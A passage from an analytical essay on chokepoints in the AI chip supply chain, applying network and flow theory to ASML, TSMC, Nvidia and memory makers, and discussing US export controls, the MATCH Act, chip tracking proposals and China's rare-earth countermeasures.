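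The table omits Huawei, the fifth large designer, because its chips now come from a largely separate Chinese chain. Samsung, Google and Amazon each appear twice, so the table contains thirteen different firms. The makers of logic and memory are also the main customers for EUV machines, ASML's most important product. Samsung makes both logic and memory, so ASML has only five main customers for these machines. Research centres and new entrants add a few more, but the total is still tiny compared with the number of customers a hub has in the tax records.

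If every firm traded with every firm at the next step of the supply chain, ASML would have five links, as would each maker of logic or memory. Nvidia and AMD would have ten, Google and Amazon eleven, and the three remaining chip owners four. This assumption overstates the real number of links. The average would be about six and a half. No firm would be far enough above the average to count as a hub, and ASML would be below it. The usual attack, which removes the best-connected nodes first, would start with Google and Amazon. If ASML disappeared instead, the other twelve firms would still form a single connected network, but none of them could obtain a new EUV machine.

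This chain has too few nodes, and too narrow a range of degrees, for anyone to fit a meaningful power law. A power law describes how the share of nodes declines as degree doubles repeatedly, but the degrees here span less than two doublings. For every category of direct evidence except the weakest, Broido and Clauset require at least 50 nodes in the part of the distribution that follows the power law, and this chain has only thirteen nodes in total. The standard error of a fitted exponent γ is roughly (γ − 1)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of nodes used. With thirteen nodes and an estimate of 2.5, the true value could easily lie anywhere between 1.7 and 3.3, an interval that extends past both ends of the scale-free range.

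Adding the thousands of firms that provide screws, cables and chemicals would make it possible to fit a power law, and ASML might become a hub because it buys from so many of them. But the exponent would mostly describe the trade in screws and cables, and ASML's degree would reflect how many suppliers it has, not how much its customers depend on it. Premise 3 is therefore false for the leading-edge firms, and even if it were true of the wider network, we would learn little from it about those firms.

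This does not make the chain safe, because one step cannot replace another. In the long run, each step needs at least one working firm.

Suppose each firm has a 10% chance of dropping out, independently of the others, and any survivor can serve all the customers at its step. The chance that all three logic makers drop out is only 0.1%, and the same is true of the three memory makers. But ASML has a 10% chance of dropping out, so the chain has about a 10% chance of losing a necessary step. If ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are equally irreplaceable, that chance rises to about 27%. By contrast, randomly removing a tenth of the nodes from a large scale-free network would barely affect its connectivity.

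If we leave Zeiss and Trumpf aside, the same arithmetic implies that a second maker of EUV machines that could serve every customer would reduce the risk from about 10% to about 1%, even though it would add only one node and five links to the map.

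## What makes a supplier a chokepoint, if not its number of links?

A useful measure of dependence should rank ASML above Amazon, although ASML has fewer links. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, warns against calling every constraint a "chokepoint". For example, a shortage of skilled workers can slow a whole industry, but it is a chokepoint only if it is concentrated in one node whose failure blocks the rest. The mathematics for measuring this kind of dependence predates the work on scale-free networks and deals with flow rather than connectedness.

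### The smallest cut

In 1954, T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross described a simplified model of Soviet railway traffic. Goods travel from a source to a destination along links that can each carry only a limited quantity. A cut is any set of links whose removal leaves no route from the source to the destination, and its capacity is the total quantity its links can carry. According to the max-flow min-cut theorem, the most that can get through the network equals the capacity of the minimum cut, which is the cut with the smallest capacity.

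Everything that reaches the destination has to cross every cut somewhere, so the flow can't exceed the capacity of any cut, including the smallest. The theorem also says that the network can always reach this limit. To see why, suppose the flow is already as large as possible, and mark every node that additional goods could still reach from the source, whether through spare capacity or by rerouting other goods. The destination is not marked, because otherwise the flow could grow. All links leading out of the marked area must be full, and together they form a cut whose capacity equals the flow.

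Suppose the only foundry in an industry buys all its machines from one toolmaker. It sells 90% of its chips directly to nine large manufacturers and the other 10% to a distributor, which resells them to 49 small firms. The distributor has 50 links, the foundry has 11 and the toolmaker has one.

If the distributor closes, the flow of chips falls by 10% at most, and by less if the foundry can deliver to some of the small firms itself. If the toolmaker closes, nothing happens at first, because the foundry still has its machines. But if a tenth of those machines wear out each year, output will be down by 10% after one year and by half after five, and production will stop after ten. The toolmaker's single link is a minimum cut, since every chip uses machine time supplied through it. For the first year, though, losing the toolmaker does no more damage than losing the distributor.

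| Firm | Links | Betweenness | Flow eventually lost if it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | 50 | 1,715 | at most 10% |
| Foundry | 11 | 545 | 100% |
| Toolmaker | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Betweenness counts the pairs of other firms whose shortest connecting path runs through a given firm. Although it takes the whole network into account, not only a firm's direct partners, it produces the same wrong order as degree in this example. A firm with a single link always scores zero, because no path can enter it and leave again.

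Real data on the chip industry show a milder version of the same problem. Graham, Dani and Gregoriou (2026), in *Strategic bottlenecks in the semiconductor industry supply chain*, used betweenness to pick eight bottleneck firms from a network of 122 firms and 140 links in a Bloomberg database. TSMC scored highest, at 4,850, with 39 links. ASML scored lowest of the eight, at 1,201, with 15 links, behind three makers of chip-design software (Mentor, Cadence and Synopsys). When Graham and colleagues then considered which firms customers could replace, they named TSMC and ASML as the most critical and classed Cadence and Synopsys as "non-critical". The scores are rough because the database covers only disclosed relations between large listed companies. Nvidia, for instance, appears with just four links.

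A cut can also consist of several firms. A chip designer can replace Cadence's design software with Synopsys's or Mentor's, so none of the three is a chokepoint by itself. But Dallas's *Rethinking Export Controls* puts American firms and technology at over 90% of the market for this software. If the American government bars all three firms from selling to a customer, that customer has almost no other supplier. The same applies to the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Any ranking of individual firms overlooks groups like these.

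### A chip needs every input at once

On a railway, different routes are alternatives, and goods that can't take one line may take another. The inputs to a product are not alternatives in this sense. A factory with plenty of logic dies and no memory can't make up for the missing memory by using more logic. Its output follows the scarcest-input rule:

output = the smallest value, across all inputs, of (quantity available ÷ quantity needed per unit)

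Suppose a company makes a chip like Nvidia's Blackwell, which has two logic dies and eight stacks of memory. Suppose also that it can get 2 million logic dies, 6 million stacks of memory and enough packaging for 1.2 million chips. The logic dies would be enough for 1 million chips, but the memory would be enough for only 750,000, so the company makes 750,000.

If a ban takes away a quarter of the company's logic dies, output doesn't fall, because the remaining 1.5 million are still enough for 750,000 chips, but losing a tenth of its memory reduces output by a tenth. The ban on logic may still limit output later. If the memory supply grows to 8 million stacks, the company could make a million chips with its original supply of logic dies, but only 750,000 with what the ban leaves. So the immediate effect of a ban on Huawei, for instance, depends on which input Huawei is shortest of when the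 ban begins.

Each input reaches the factory through its own network, so the rule can be combined with the minimum cut of each network. Dividing the capacity of each cut by the quantity of that input needed per chip gives the number of chips the input allows, and the smallest of these numbers is the limit on output. Output can be lower still when inputs compete for the same capacity, as when the makers of logic and memory both want EUV machines. The rule is exact only if the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily a producer can replace one input with another, is zero.

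### How far a shortage spreads

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) applies the scarcest-input rule to a model of the world economy. Every producer uses labour and inputs in set proportions. In the short run, nobody can change these proportions or prices, find new suppliers or move workers. If a producer's output falls by 10%, each of its customers receives 10% less from it. Each customer then cuts its own output in line with its scarcest input, so its customers also receive less, and the cuts spread until no producer has to cut further.

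In the long run, prices adjust and workers move to where they are needed, so the main loss is the extra cost of making the missing input. For a 5% disruption to integrated circuits, a $500 billion market, Elliott and Jackson put this loss at about 5% of the market, or $25 billion. In the short run, the world loses 5% of all final goods that depend on circuits at any stage of their production. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion.

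The short-run loss depends on the value of everything made further down the chain, which is why a part that costs a few cents can stop car production. Neither calculation uses the number of customers a chip firm has.

The larger figure is an upper limit. The loss reaches this limit if every producer of the input suffers the same shortfall and all makers of any given product use the same inputs. The loss also reaches it if the network has no loops and every path from raw materials to final goods passes through an affected producer. Otherwise, unaffected suppliers and makers that use different inputs can reduce the loss.

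Elliott and Jackson cite research on the 2011 earthquake in Japan as evidence that shortages spread. The country lost an estimated 0.47 percentage points of growth, and disruption within the disaster area explains less than 0.1 points of that.

The model suits memory chips better than lithography machines. It assumes that producers use up their inputs and have to keep buying them, but a foundry keeps its machines for years. If EUV machines were restricted, the short-run loss would therefore come late, and some of the adjustments that the model rules out could have begun by then.

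### Which supply would a country withhold?

Elliott and Jackson also examine how a government could deliberately create shortages. They define one country's power over another as the largest ratio it can achieve between the target's percentage loss of GDP and its own. In one of their examples, a country with 70 units of labour withholds a tenth of an input it sells to a country with 50. This idles one unit of labour at home and five in the target country. The target loses 10% of its GDP and the restricting country loses about 1.4%, a ratio of seven.

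If the network has no loops, and the country reduces supplies without stopping any of them completely, it can achieve the highest ratio of the target's losses to its own by disrupting a single technology. A combination of measures can't have a better ratio than its best part. Suppose restricting magnets costs the target 6% of its GDP and the sender 2%, and restricting batteries costs each of them 2%. Restricting both costs the target 8% and the sender 4%, a ratio of two, compared with three for magnets alone.

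The best technology for a country to withhold is one that it nearly monopolises and that employs few of its workers, but that large industries in the target country depend on. Elliott and Jackson's example is China's rare-earth metals and magnets.

This result supports the idea that a government can do well by restricting one product, but it applies only partly to AI chips. A government willing to accept a larger loss of its own may restrict the batteries too, since that increases the total damage. The result also doesn't cover complete bans, because once one supply has stopped, cutting another can do more harm than it would have done before. The restriction on EUV machines is a complete ban, since China can't buy them at all. Finally, the ratio measures lost GDP, whereas the American controls are meant to limit China's access to advanced computing, which they could do with little damage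 to China's economy.

### Several single suppliers in one chain

Single suppliers limit what a chain can deliver even when no government restricts them. *Impact of capacity volatility and input substitutability on supply chain resilience* (Hur, Jang and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which each firm's capacity changes at random from one period to the next. Each firm produces the smallest of its capacity, its orders and the inputs it has received. The model's main result is the critical demand, the largest steady demand the network can serve without a backlog that keeps growing.

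Suppose each firm's capacity in each period is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, so it averages 1/2, and firms keep no stocks. If a product needs *N* firms and none has a substitute, the firm with the lowest capacity in each period limits the output of them all, and the critical demand is 1/(*N* + 1). A firm that depends on nobody else can serve a demand of 1/2. A machine maker with two irreplaceable suppliers, like ASML with Zeiss and Trumpf, can serve only 1/4, although each firm's capacity still averages 1/2.

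Replaceable suppliers soften this effect because their good and bad periods partly cancel out. A firm can serve a demand of 1/3 with one supplier, and about 0.37 with ten interchangeable suppliers that have the same total capacity. The gain disappears if the ten suppliers' capacities always rise and fall together. By the same reasoning, having three memory makers protects a buyer against a fire at one of them, but not against an export control that binds all three.

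Hur and colleagues then simulated a chain of 120 layers. Ordinary layers had ten firms, but at regular intervals there was a layer with only one. The more often these single-supplier layers occurred, the lower the critical demand was, so having many suppliers at most steps did not make up for having one at a few. The size of the effect won't carry over to AI chips, whose supply chain is much shorter and whose factories do not swing at random between standstill and full production. But the direction of the effect follows from the scarcest-input rule and should hold more widely.

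### How firms become hard to replace

A step has only one supplier when rivals can't copy what that supplier does. Graham and colleagues used company reports, trade journals and news coverage to trace how each of the eight firms they studied became the only supplier of its step or came close to it.

ASML grew out of the Dutch electronics company Philips and spent decades developing its machines. It holds the patents, but much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten, and its engineers have it. ASML developed the mirrors, lasers and optics jointly with specialist suppliers and bought some companies outright, so a rival would also need to build a similar group of suppliers. Customers still depend on ASML after the sale, because the machines need its software and maintenance staff.

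The other firms combine similar advantages in different proportions. TSMC has factories that few competitors could afford, a lead in manufacturing technology, and close ties with customers that begin during chip design. Lam Research, an American company whose machines etch circuits and deposit thin layers of material, adjusts its processes to each customer's production line. A chipmaker needs a long period of testing before it can switch to another supplier. Nvidia's customers have written much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to adapt it to other chips.

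Graham and colleagues identify five sources of supplier power in these cases: specialised technology, control of capacity, the cost of switching, close involvement in partners' work, and concentrated demand. A firm can have all five with only a few customers. The list is plausible but untested, because the study chose its eight firms for their central position and did not compare them with firms that had the same advantages but lost their position.

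Links matter most in CUDA's case. Programmers learn it partly because so many others use it, and their work makes it more useful to the next customer. In this respect, CUDA is more like SWIFT than ASML.

### When a chokepoint is a mirage

A supplier can be irreplaceable to its customers and still give a government little leverage. Dallas argues that policymakers read too much into market shares and calls a chokepoint a "mirage" if the supply chain does not run in a straight line to the final product or if the target can reach its goals without that product.

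Huawei and SMIC both depended on products whose supply American firms dominate, but they fared differently after the United States imposed controls on them in 2019 and 2020. Huawei relied on American design software, and SMIC on American machines, some types of which come almost entirely from American makers. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, while SMIC's quarterly revenue more than doubled, from 5.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2019 to 13 billion three years later.

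Dallas attributes the difference to what each company had bought. A software supplier can withdraw a licence at once, but SMIC's machines were already in its factories and kept running. Chinese customers that had lost their foreign suppliers also turned to SMIC. State support and the worldwide chip shortage of those years probably raised its sales too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the controls. It does illustrate the delay in the toolmaker example.

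Some ways around a chokepoint avoid the restricted product altogether. During the chip shortage, Tesla rewrote its software within weeks so its cars could use chips that were easier to get. Analysts have suggested that Huawei could redesign its mobile-network equipment to use an older generation of chips.

By contrast, Dallas considers Google's Android a true chokepoint, because its millions of users and app developers make it hard to leave. When Huawei introduced its own operating system in 2021, software engineers found that it was still largely Android. But by 2024 Huawei was preparing a version that it said would contain no Android code, so even this chokepoint may not be permanent.

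AI chips only partly meet the first condition, a chain that runs in a straight line. SMIC's DUV machines offer a way around EUV, and Dallas expected they could take the company one generation further, but no more, at high cost and with many defective chips. In terms of cuts, this is a second route, but judging by Huawei's small output, its capacity is far below that of the EUV route. ASML also builds the most advanced DUV machines, so stopping their sale would reduce the second route's capacity too, though only gradually.

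The second condition, that the target needs the final product, is even weaker for AI chips, because an AI developer needs computing power but doesn't have to own the chips or keep them in its own country. Under the American rules as Dallas described them in 2024, a Chinese company could place the most advanced chips in a data centre abroad and train its models there. It could also link more chips of a simpler kind at home, though this would cost more and be less efficient.

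A minimum cut refers to a particular destination. If the destination is a data centre in China, a ban on exporting chips to China can form a cut for Nvidia's chips. If the destination is a Chinese company's AI model, the cut must also include the data centres abroad that the company can use.

This is a strong objection to treating market share as a measure of leverage, but ASML and TSMC are still chokepoints. A phone company may be able to redesign its equipment around an older chip and lose little. An AI developer that does the same needs many more chips for the same computing power. If it trains its models abroad instead, it still depends on chips from leading-edge foundries and on the EUV machines used to make them.

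## Is an export control the same as removing a hub?

An export control forbids a firm to sell to certain buyers, so it cuts some of the firm's links but leaves the firm in business and in the network. This contradicts premise 4, that restricting a few firms removes the network's hubs. Nvidia's annual revenue was $27 billion in the year to January 2023, shortly after the United States first restricted its sales to China, and $130 billion two years later.

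### Cutting links and deleting nodes

In the percolation example with ninety small nodes and ten hubs, removing the hubs destroyed about 147 of the 190 links and broke the network into fragments. Suppose instead that a government puts five of the small nodes on a list and forbids the hubs to trade with them. Those five have ten links in total, slightly more than half of them to hubs, so the ban cuts about five links. The other 85 small nodes keep all their links, and the giant component survives.

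Whether the hubs vanish or are only banned from selling to a listed buyer, that buyer has a 28% chance of immediately losing both its links and a 50% chance of losing one. But if the hubs vanish, a small firm that still trades with the listed buyer has probably lost suppliers too. Under the ban, that firm can still buy from the hubs and resell to the listed buyer, which is how restricted chips reach China through third countries.

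Whether a control removes a hub therefore depends on the network being considered. A ban on selling EUV machines to China cuts ASML's links to a few potential customers in the network of the whole industry, but it removes the only maker of EUV machines from the network of firms that supply Chinese chip factories. Premise 4 is roughly true of the second network, provided that the ban is complete and nobody resells the product.

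### What the controls cover in December 2026

US rules issued in October 2022 required companies to get a licence before exporting to China the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, or equipment for factories that make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections to other chips kept them below the limit. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department changed the rules to cover these chips too, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20.

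Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023, Japan on 23 types of chipmaking equipment and the Netherlands on ASML's newer immersion DUV machines. The Netherlands added two older models in 2024. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In December 2024 the United States restricted HBM and more kinds of machinery.

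*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, finds no substantive update to the American rules on chips and chipmaking equipment after that date. But policy on individual Nvidia chips changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, which halted sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review H200 applications case by case.

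According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), that policy still applies, but Nvidia has stopped selling H200 chips under licence. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter. The Chinese government can also cut these links. In 2025, its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the United States had allowed sales to resume.

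The newest American rule, issued on 16 November 2026, targets remote access to advanced chips. Dallas described in 2024 how a Chinese company can use such access to train its models in a data centre abroad. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, quotes the foreign ministry calling the rule "typical economic coercion".

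| Product or service | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | No sales to China, past or present |
| Immersion DUV machines | Dutch licence needed; older models have reached China in large numbers |
| High-bandwidth memory | US licence needed, including for Korean products made with American technology |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips | No sales allowed |
| Nvidia H200 chips | US licence possible case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling |
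| Remote use of chips abroad | Subject of the US rule of 16 November |

### Barring a buyer and closing a supplier

Suppose the world can make 100 units of AI computing power a year, buyers want more than that, and Chinese companies would get 10 of the 100. If the United States and its allies bar Chinese companies from buying, the manufacturers sell those 10 units to other buyers. Suppose instead that Micron, which has about 18% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stops production. If memory is the scarcest input, nobody can make up the loss, and buyers share it equally, then each buyer gets 18% less computing power.

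| | China | Other buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Ban on sales to China | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Micron stops production | 8.2 | 73.8 | 82 |

The ban cuts off China's entire supply and gives the other buyers 11% more, while closing Micron's factories leaves China with still a tenth of the supply, but of a smaller total. A government that wants to deny chips to one country should therefore bar that country from buying them. Slowing AI everywhere requires producing fewer chips, because banning one buyer during a shortage only moves computing power to its competitors, who may then advance faster.

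American lawmakers have used the same reasoning. The GAIN AI Act would have barred companies from exporting American-made chips to China while customers in the United States were still waiting for them. Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* reports that the Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill for 2026, but Nvidia, with support from the White House, successfully lobbied Congress to drop it. A rule of this kind cuts links only during a shortage, until American orders are filled.

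The total stays at 100 only because other buyers are waiting. If Nvidia had capacity to spare, a ban on China would reduce sales to 90, and the lost revenue could discourage investment in new factories. The same distinction applies to lithography machines. ASML's EUV output is limited, so other chipmakers can take the machines that China can't buy. Its DUV sales to China may be harder to replace. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that a bill now before Congress puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk.

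A control on machines also limits the supply of chips, because companies like SMIC need to buy lithography machines to make the chips they sell. Chinese chip production falls below what it would have been, but world production need not fall if the machines go to factories elsewhere.

### Denying access and watching what passes

Farrell and Newman call using a hub against other countries "weaponised interdependence", and they distinguish two effects. With the chokepoint effect, a state denies its rivals access to the hub. In 2012, for instance, the European Union, under American pressure, required the bank-messaging service SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. With the panopticon effect, the state watches what passes through the hub. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and trace terrorist financing.

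A hub's number of links matters more for monitoring others than for denying them access. ASML could deny EUV machines to the whole world, but its sales records show only what a few chipmakers have bought. Nvidia and the large data-centre companies have many more customers, and their records come much closer to showing who is building large AI models. Denying access can also reduce monitoring. A bank that SWIFT has disconnected no longer sends SWIFT messages that can be monitored, and a Chinese developer that switches from rented American chips to Huawei's stops appearing in American companies' records.

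Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, propose using chip suppliers for both purposes. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Chips are physical goods that sellers can count and withhold, and only a few firms can make the best ones. They propose, among other measures, an international register where producers and resellers would record who holds each advanced chip, and requiring data-centre companies to report very large uses of computing power. They also warn that such oversight could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommend exempting small-scale computing.

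The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips that shows whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The department could choose among methods such as location checks and periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill does not require audits to be random, so an owner could move illicit chips out of the building before inspectors arrive. The objection is reasonable, though the department could still order surprise visits.

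The industry's main trade association opposes the bill, but Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the tracking was technically feasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Location tracking provides less visibility than Sastry and colleagues had in mind. It can show that a chip has moved to China, but not which model somebody is training on it.

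### Who can order the cut?

According to Farrell and Newman, legal authority over a hub is useful only to a state whose institutions can exercise it. The United States has direct authority over Nvidia and the other large American designers of AI chips. It has less over the leading makers of memory chips, logic chips and lithography machines, because most of them are foreign.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the American government can control a foreign-made product if the manufacturer used American technology, software or machinery. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and the 2024 HBM control applies to SK Hynix and Samsung through the same rule. But the United States exempted Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from similar restrictions in 2024 and has negotiated with their governments instead.

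According to ChinaTalk, the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are barred from servicing machines in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter controls, says Chinese companies have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and use them to make advanced logic chips.

The number of governments that must agree depends on how many suppliers can do the same job. The Dutch government alone can stop the sale of new EUV machines. Immersion DUV machines also come from Nikon in Japan, so a complete ban requires both governments to agree. If either government allows sales, buyers can still get as many machines as that country's suppliers can make.

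### The MATCH Act

The bill that threatens ASML's sales would set a deadline where the United States has relied on persuasion. Republicans and Democrats introduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to list the machines that China and a few other "countries of concern" cannot adequately make for themselves.

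Under that provision, headed "Identifying chokepoints", a machine goes on the list unless a country of concern can make enough of them to meet 75% of the combined demand of all such countries, at a quality that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would accept as readily as the market leader's. The number of links plays no part in this test. The bill also requires some machines to be listed, including all immersion DUV machines and the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory such as HBM.

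The bill then combines two kinds of restriction:

- For the listed machines, it requires a licence for any sale or servicing in China and instructs officials to refuse it. It exempts existing factories that foreign companies still own and run, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an.
- For certain Chinese buyers, it extends the restriction from the listed machines to almost any product made with American technology. These buyers include all Chinese factories that make advanced chips, all facilities of Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, Hua Hong and YMTC, and all Chinese makers of chip machinery.

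The first restriction stops an unlisted Chinese firm from buying a machine for a listed one. The second covers the spare parts and ordinary tools that a list of critical machines would miss. Servicing includes remote help, software updates, training and advice.

Allied countries that make such machines would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. The American government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps. After that, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict either the foreign machines or their essential components. It would have authority over any machine that contained American content, or even a single chip presumed to have been made with American technology. The department could lift these restrictions once the ally had adopted its own.

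If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or on 28 August with the full extension. Buyers could stock up on machines before then, a risk noted in the bill.

ChinaTalk finds the House and Senate versions nearly identical in substance, though the Senate's puts more emphasis on offering allies incentives. Another difference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, is that the House committee removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep holes into chips at very low temperatures. Supporters expect the most from the limits on servicing, because lithography machines need constant maintenance. It is uncertain how long Chinese factories could keep the machines running without it.

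The Dutch government has objected mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. In November 2026, the foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. Four days later the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls and not impose them on each other. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December. *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that Dutch MPs appealed directly to American lawmakers, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect.

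ASML also has money at stake. China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, and the company expects that share to fall to about a fifth in 2026. If the bill passes, the Dutch government intends to ask Washington not to apply it, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

The bill is not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it, together with the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to join the package. Faisal reports that negotiators had by then softened the rule on servicing, so that companies such as ASML could ask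 for American permission instead of facing a ban.

Even so, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego says the MATCH Act is too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress can't amend it in time (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 8 December 2026). He still expects enough support for further restrictions on advanced chip technology.

### What Cold War controls suggest

The United States has tried both persuasion and compulsion before. From 1949 to 1994, it and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. The committee had no founding treaty, and each government enforced the common lists under its own laws. A stricter list for China lasted only until 1957, when Britain abandoned it and most other members followed. Under a 1951 American law, countries that sold forbidden goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American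 aid, but successive presidents used the law's exceptions to continue the aid.

The best-known attempt to force foreign firms to follow American export controls came in 1982. The Reagan administration ordered foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign firms using American technology, to stop supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told the firms to honour their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the order after a few months. The United States had authority over the technology, but the factories were in countries whose governments wanted the pipeline.

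ChinaTalk uses this case as a warning but expects a milder conflict over the MATCH Act. Washington has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for years, and both have tacitly accepted the foreign direct product rule when it stops the smuggling of machines. Losing sales to China also harms particular companies, whereas European leaders considered Soviet gas important to their energy security. The opposition in November and December was broad, but it consisted of statements, letters and lobbying, not orders to defy American law.

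The Cold War record also suggests that a threat against allies is only as strong as an administration's willingness to carry it out. The MATCH Act tries to remove that choice by making the restrictions compulsory after the deadline. But ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce little more than the minimum, and the administration would still have considerable discretion in permitting servicing.

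### China's controls on rare earths

China also controls an important supply, refining about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, aircraft and machinery. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week.

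The two governments reached a truce in June, and China resumed larger deliveries of magnets. The magnet shortage had helped restore sales of the H20 chip, which Washington allowed again in July. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked that decision to the agreement on magnets.

In October 2025, China announced much broader rules that closely resembled American ones. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, China suspended the rules for a year. The United States suspended a recent rule that had extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists.

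Retaliation changes Elliott and Jackson's ratio of the target's losses to the sender's. In the earlier magnet example, the cut costs the target 6% of its GDP and the sender 2%. If the target's response costs the sender another 4%, the ratio falls from three to about one, ignoring what the response costs the target. A country that depends on its rival for another essential input may therefore be unable to sustain a cut that would cost it little without retaliation. Percolation theory does not include retaliation by the nodes that lose their links.

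China has prepared for further disputes. On 7 April 2026, its State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws that reach unlawfully into other countries and harm China's interests. ChinaTalk suggests that China might respond less harshly to the MATCH Act than to a presidential order, since Trump could say that Congress left him no choice. But it adds that China might ignore the distinction and restrict rare earths again.

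## Do supply networks route around a removed hub?

Premise 5 is that the network does not repair itself in the time that matters. This is true in percolation theory because deleted nodes stay deleted and the remaining nodes never form new links. But real traders look for new partners, especially when a restriction drives up the price of what they sell. Much of the evidence on how they respond comes from illegal trade, where police deliberately remove people from the network.

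### Removing hubs from a fixed map

Patel, Rorres and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative methods of identifying the key nodes in the illegal wildlife trade*, used media and official reports of intercepted shipments from August 2010 to December 2013 to map the smuggling of elephant, rhinoceros and tiger products between countries. They searched each map for the six countries whose removal would do the most damage to the smuggling network.

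| Animal | Shipments | Countries | Share of countries removed | Pairs of countries left without a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 232 | 59 | 10% | 89.5% |
| Rhinoceros | 165 | 39 | 15% | 92.3% |
| Tiger | 108 | 21 | 29% | 98.1% |

These are large effects, but removing a country here means stopping all the illegal trade into and out of it. No police force could do that in China, which is in all three sets of six. Patel and colleagues also warn that enforcement may drive the trade further underground. They expect the routes to change little, because there are only a few ways to move such shipments between countries, but their method cannot test this.

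Stephen Pires, a criminologist at Florida International University, analyzed 31,270 large seizures made at American ports over a decade. In an interview with Nicoletti (2023), *Conservation crime scientist uncovers secrets of trade threatening world's most endangered species*, he estimates that removing five ports would disrupt more than 66% of the illegal wildlife trade, whichever main mode of transport is considered. But inspectors seize only about 10% of what traffickers send, so a port can look like a hub because it has many inspectors. The estimate also assumes that traffickers who used those five ports would not switch to others.

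The same assumption underlies a simulation of arrests in the Sicilian Mafia. In *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, Cavallaro, Ficara and colleagues (2020) built two networks, one of phone calls and one of meetings, from the court records of a police operation that ended in 2007. Removing the 5% of members with the highest betweenness (those on the most shortest paths between others) shrank the largest connected piece by up to 70%. They did not study how the network might reorganise, but they note that criminal groups often find replacements for arrested members among relatives and friends.

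### When the network responds

Removing hubs has smaller and less lasting effects in studies that let the network respond. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, combined Dutch police intelligence data with a computer model of how criminal networks recover from different disruption strategies. They found that a network might even become stronger after a targeted attack, although a more efficient network is also less secure and gives the police new opportunities. They recommend intervening early, before a network has organised itself to withstand attacks, and expect success to take a long time.

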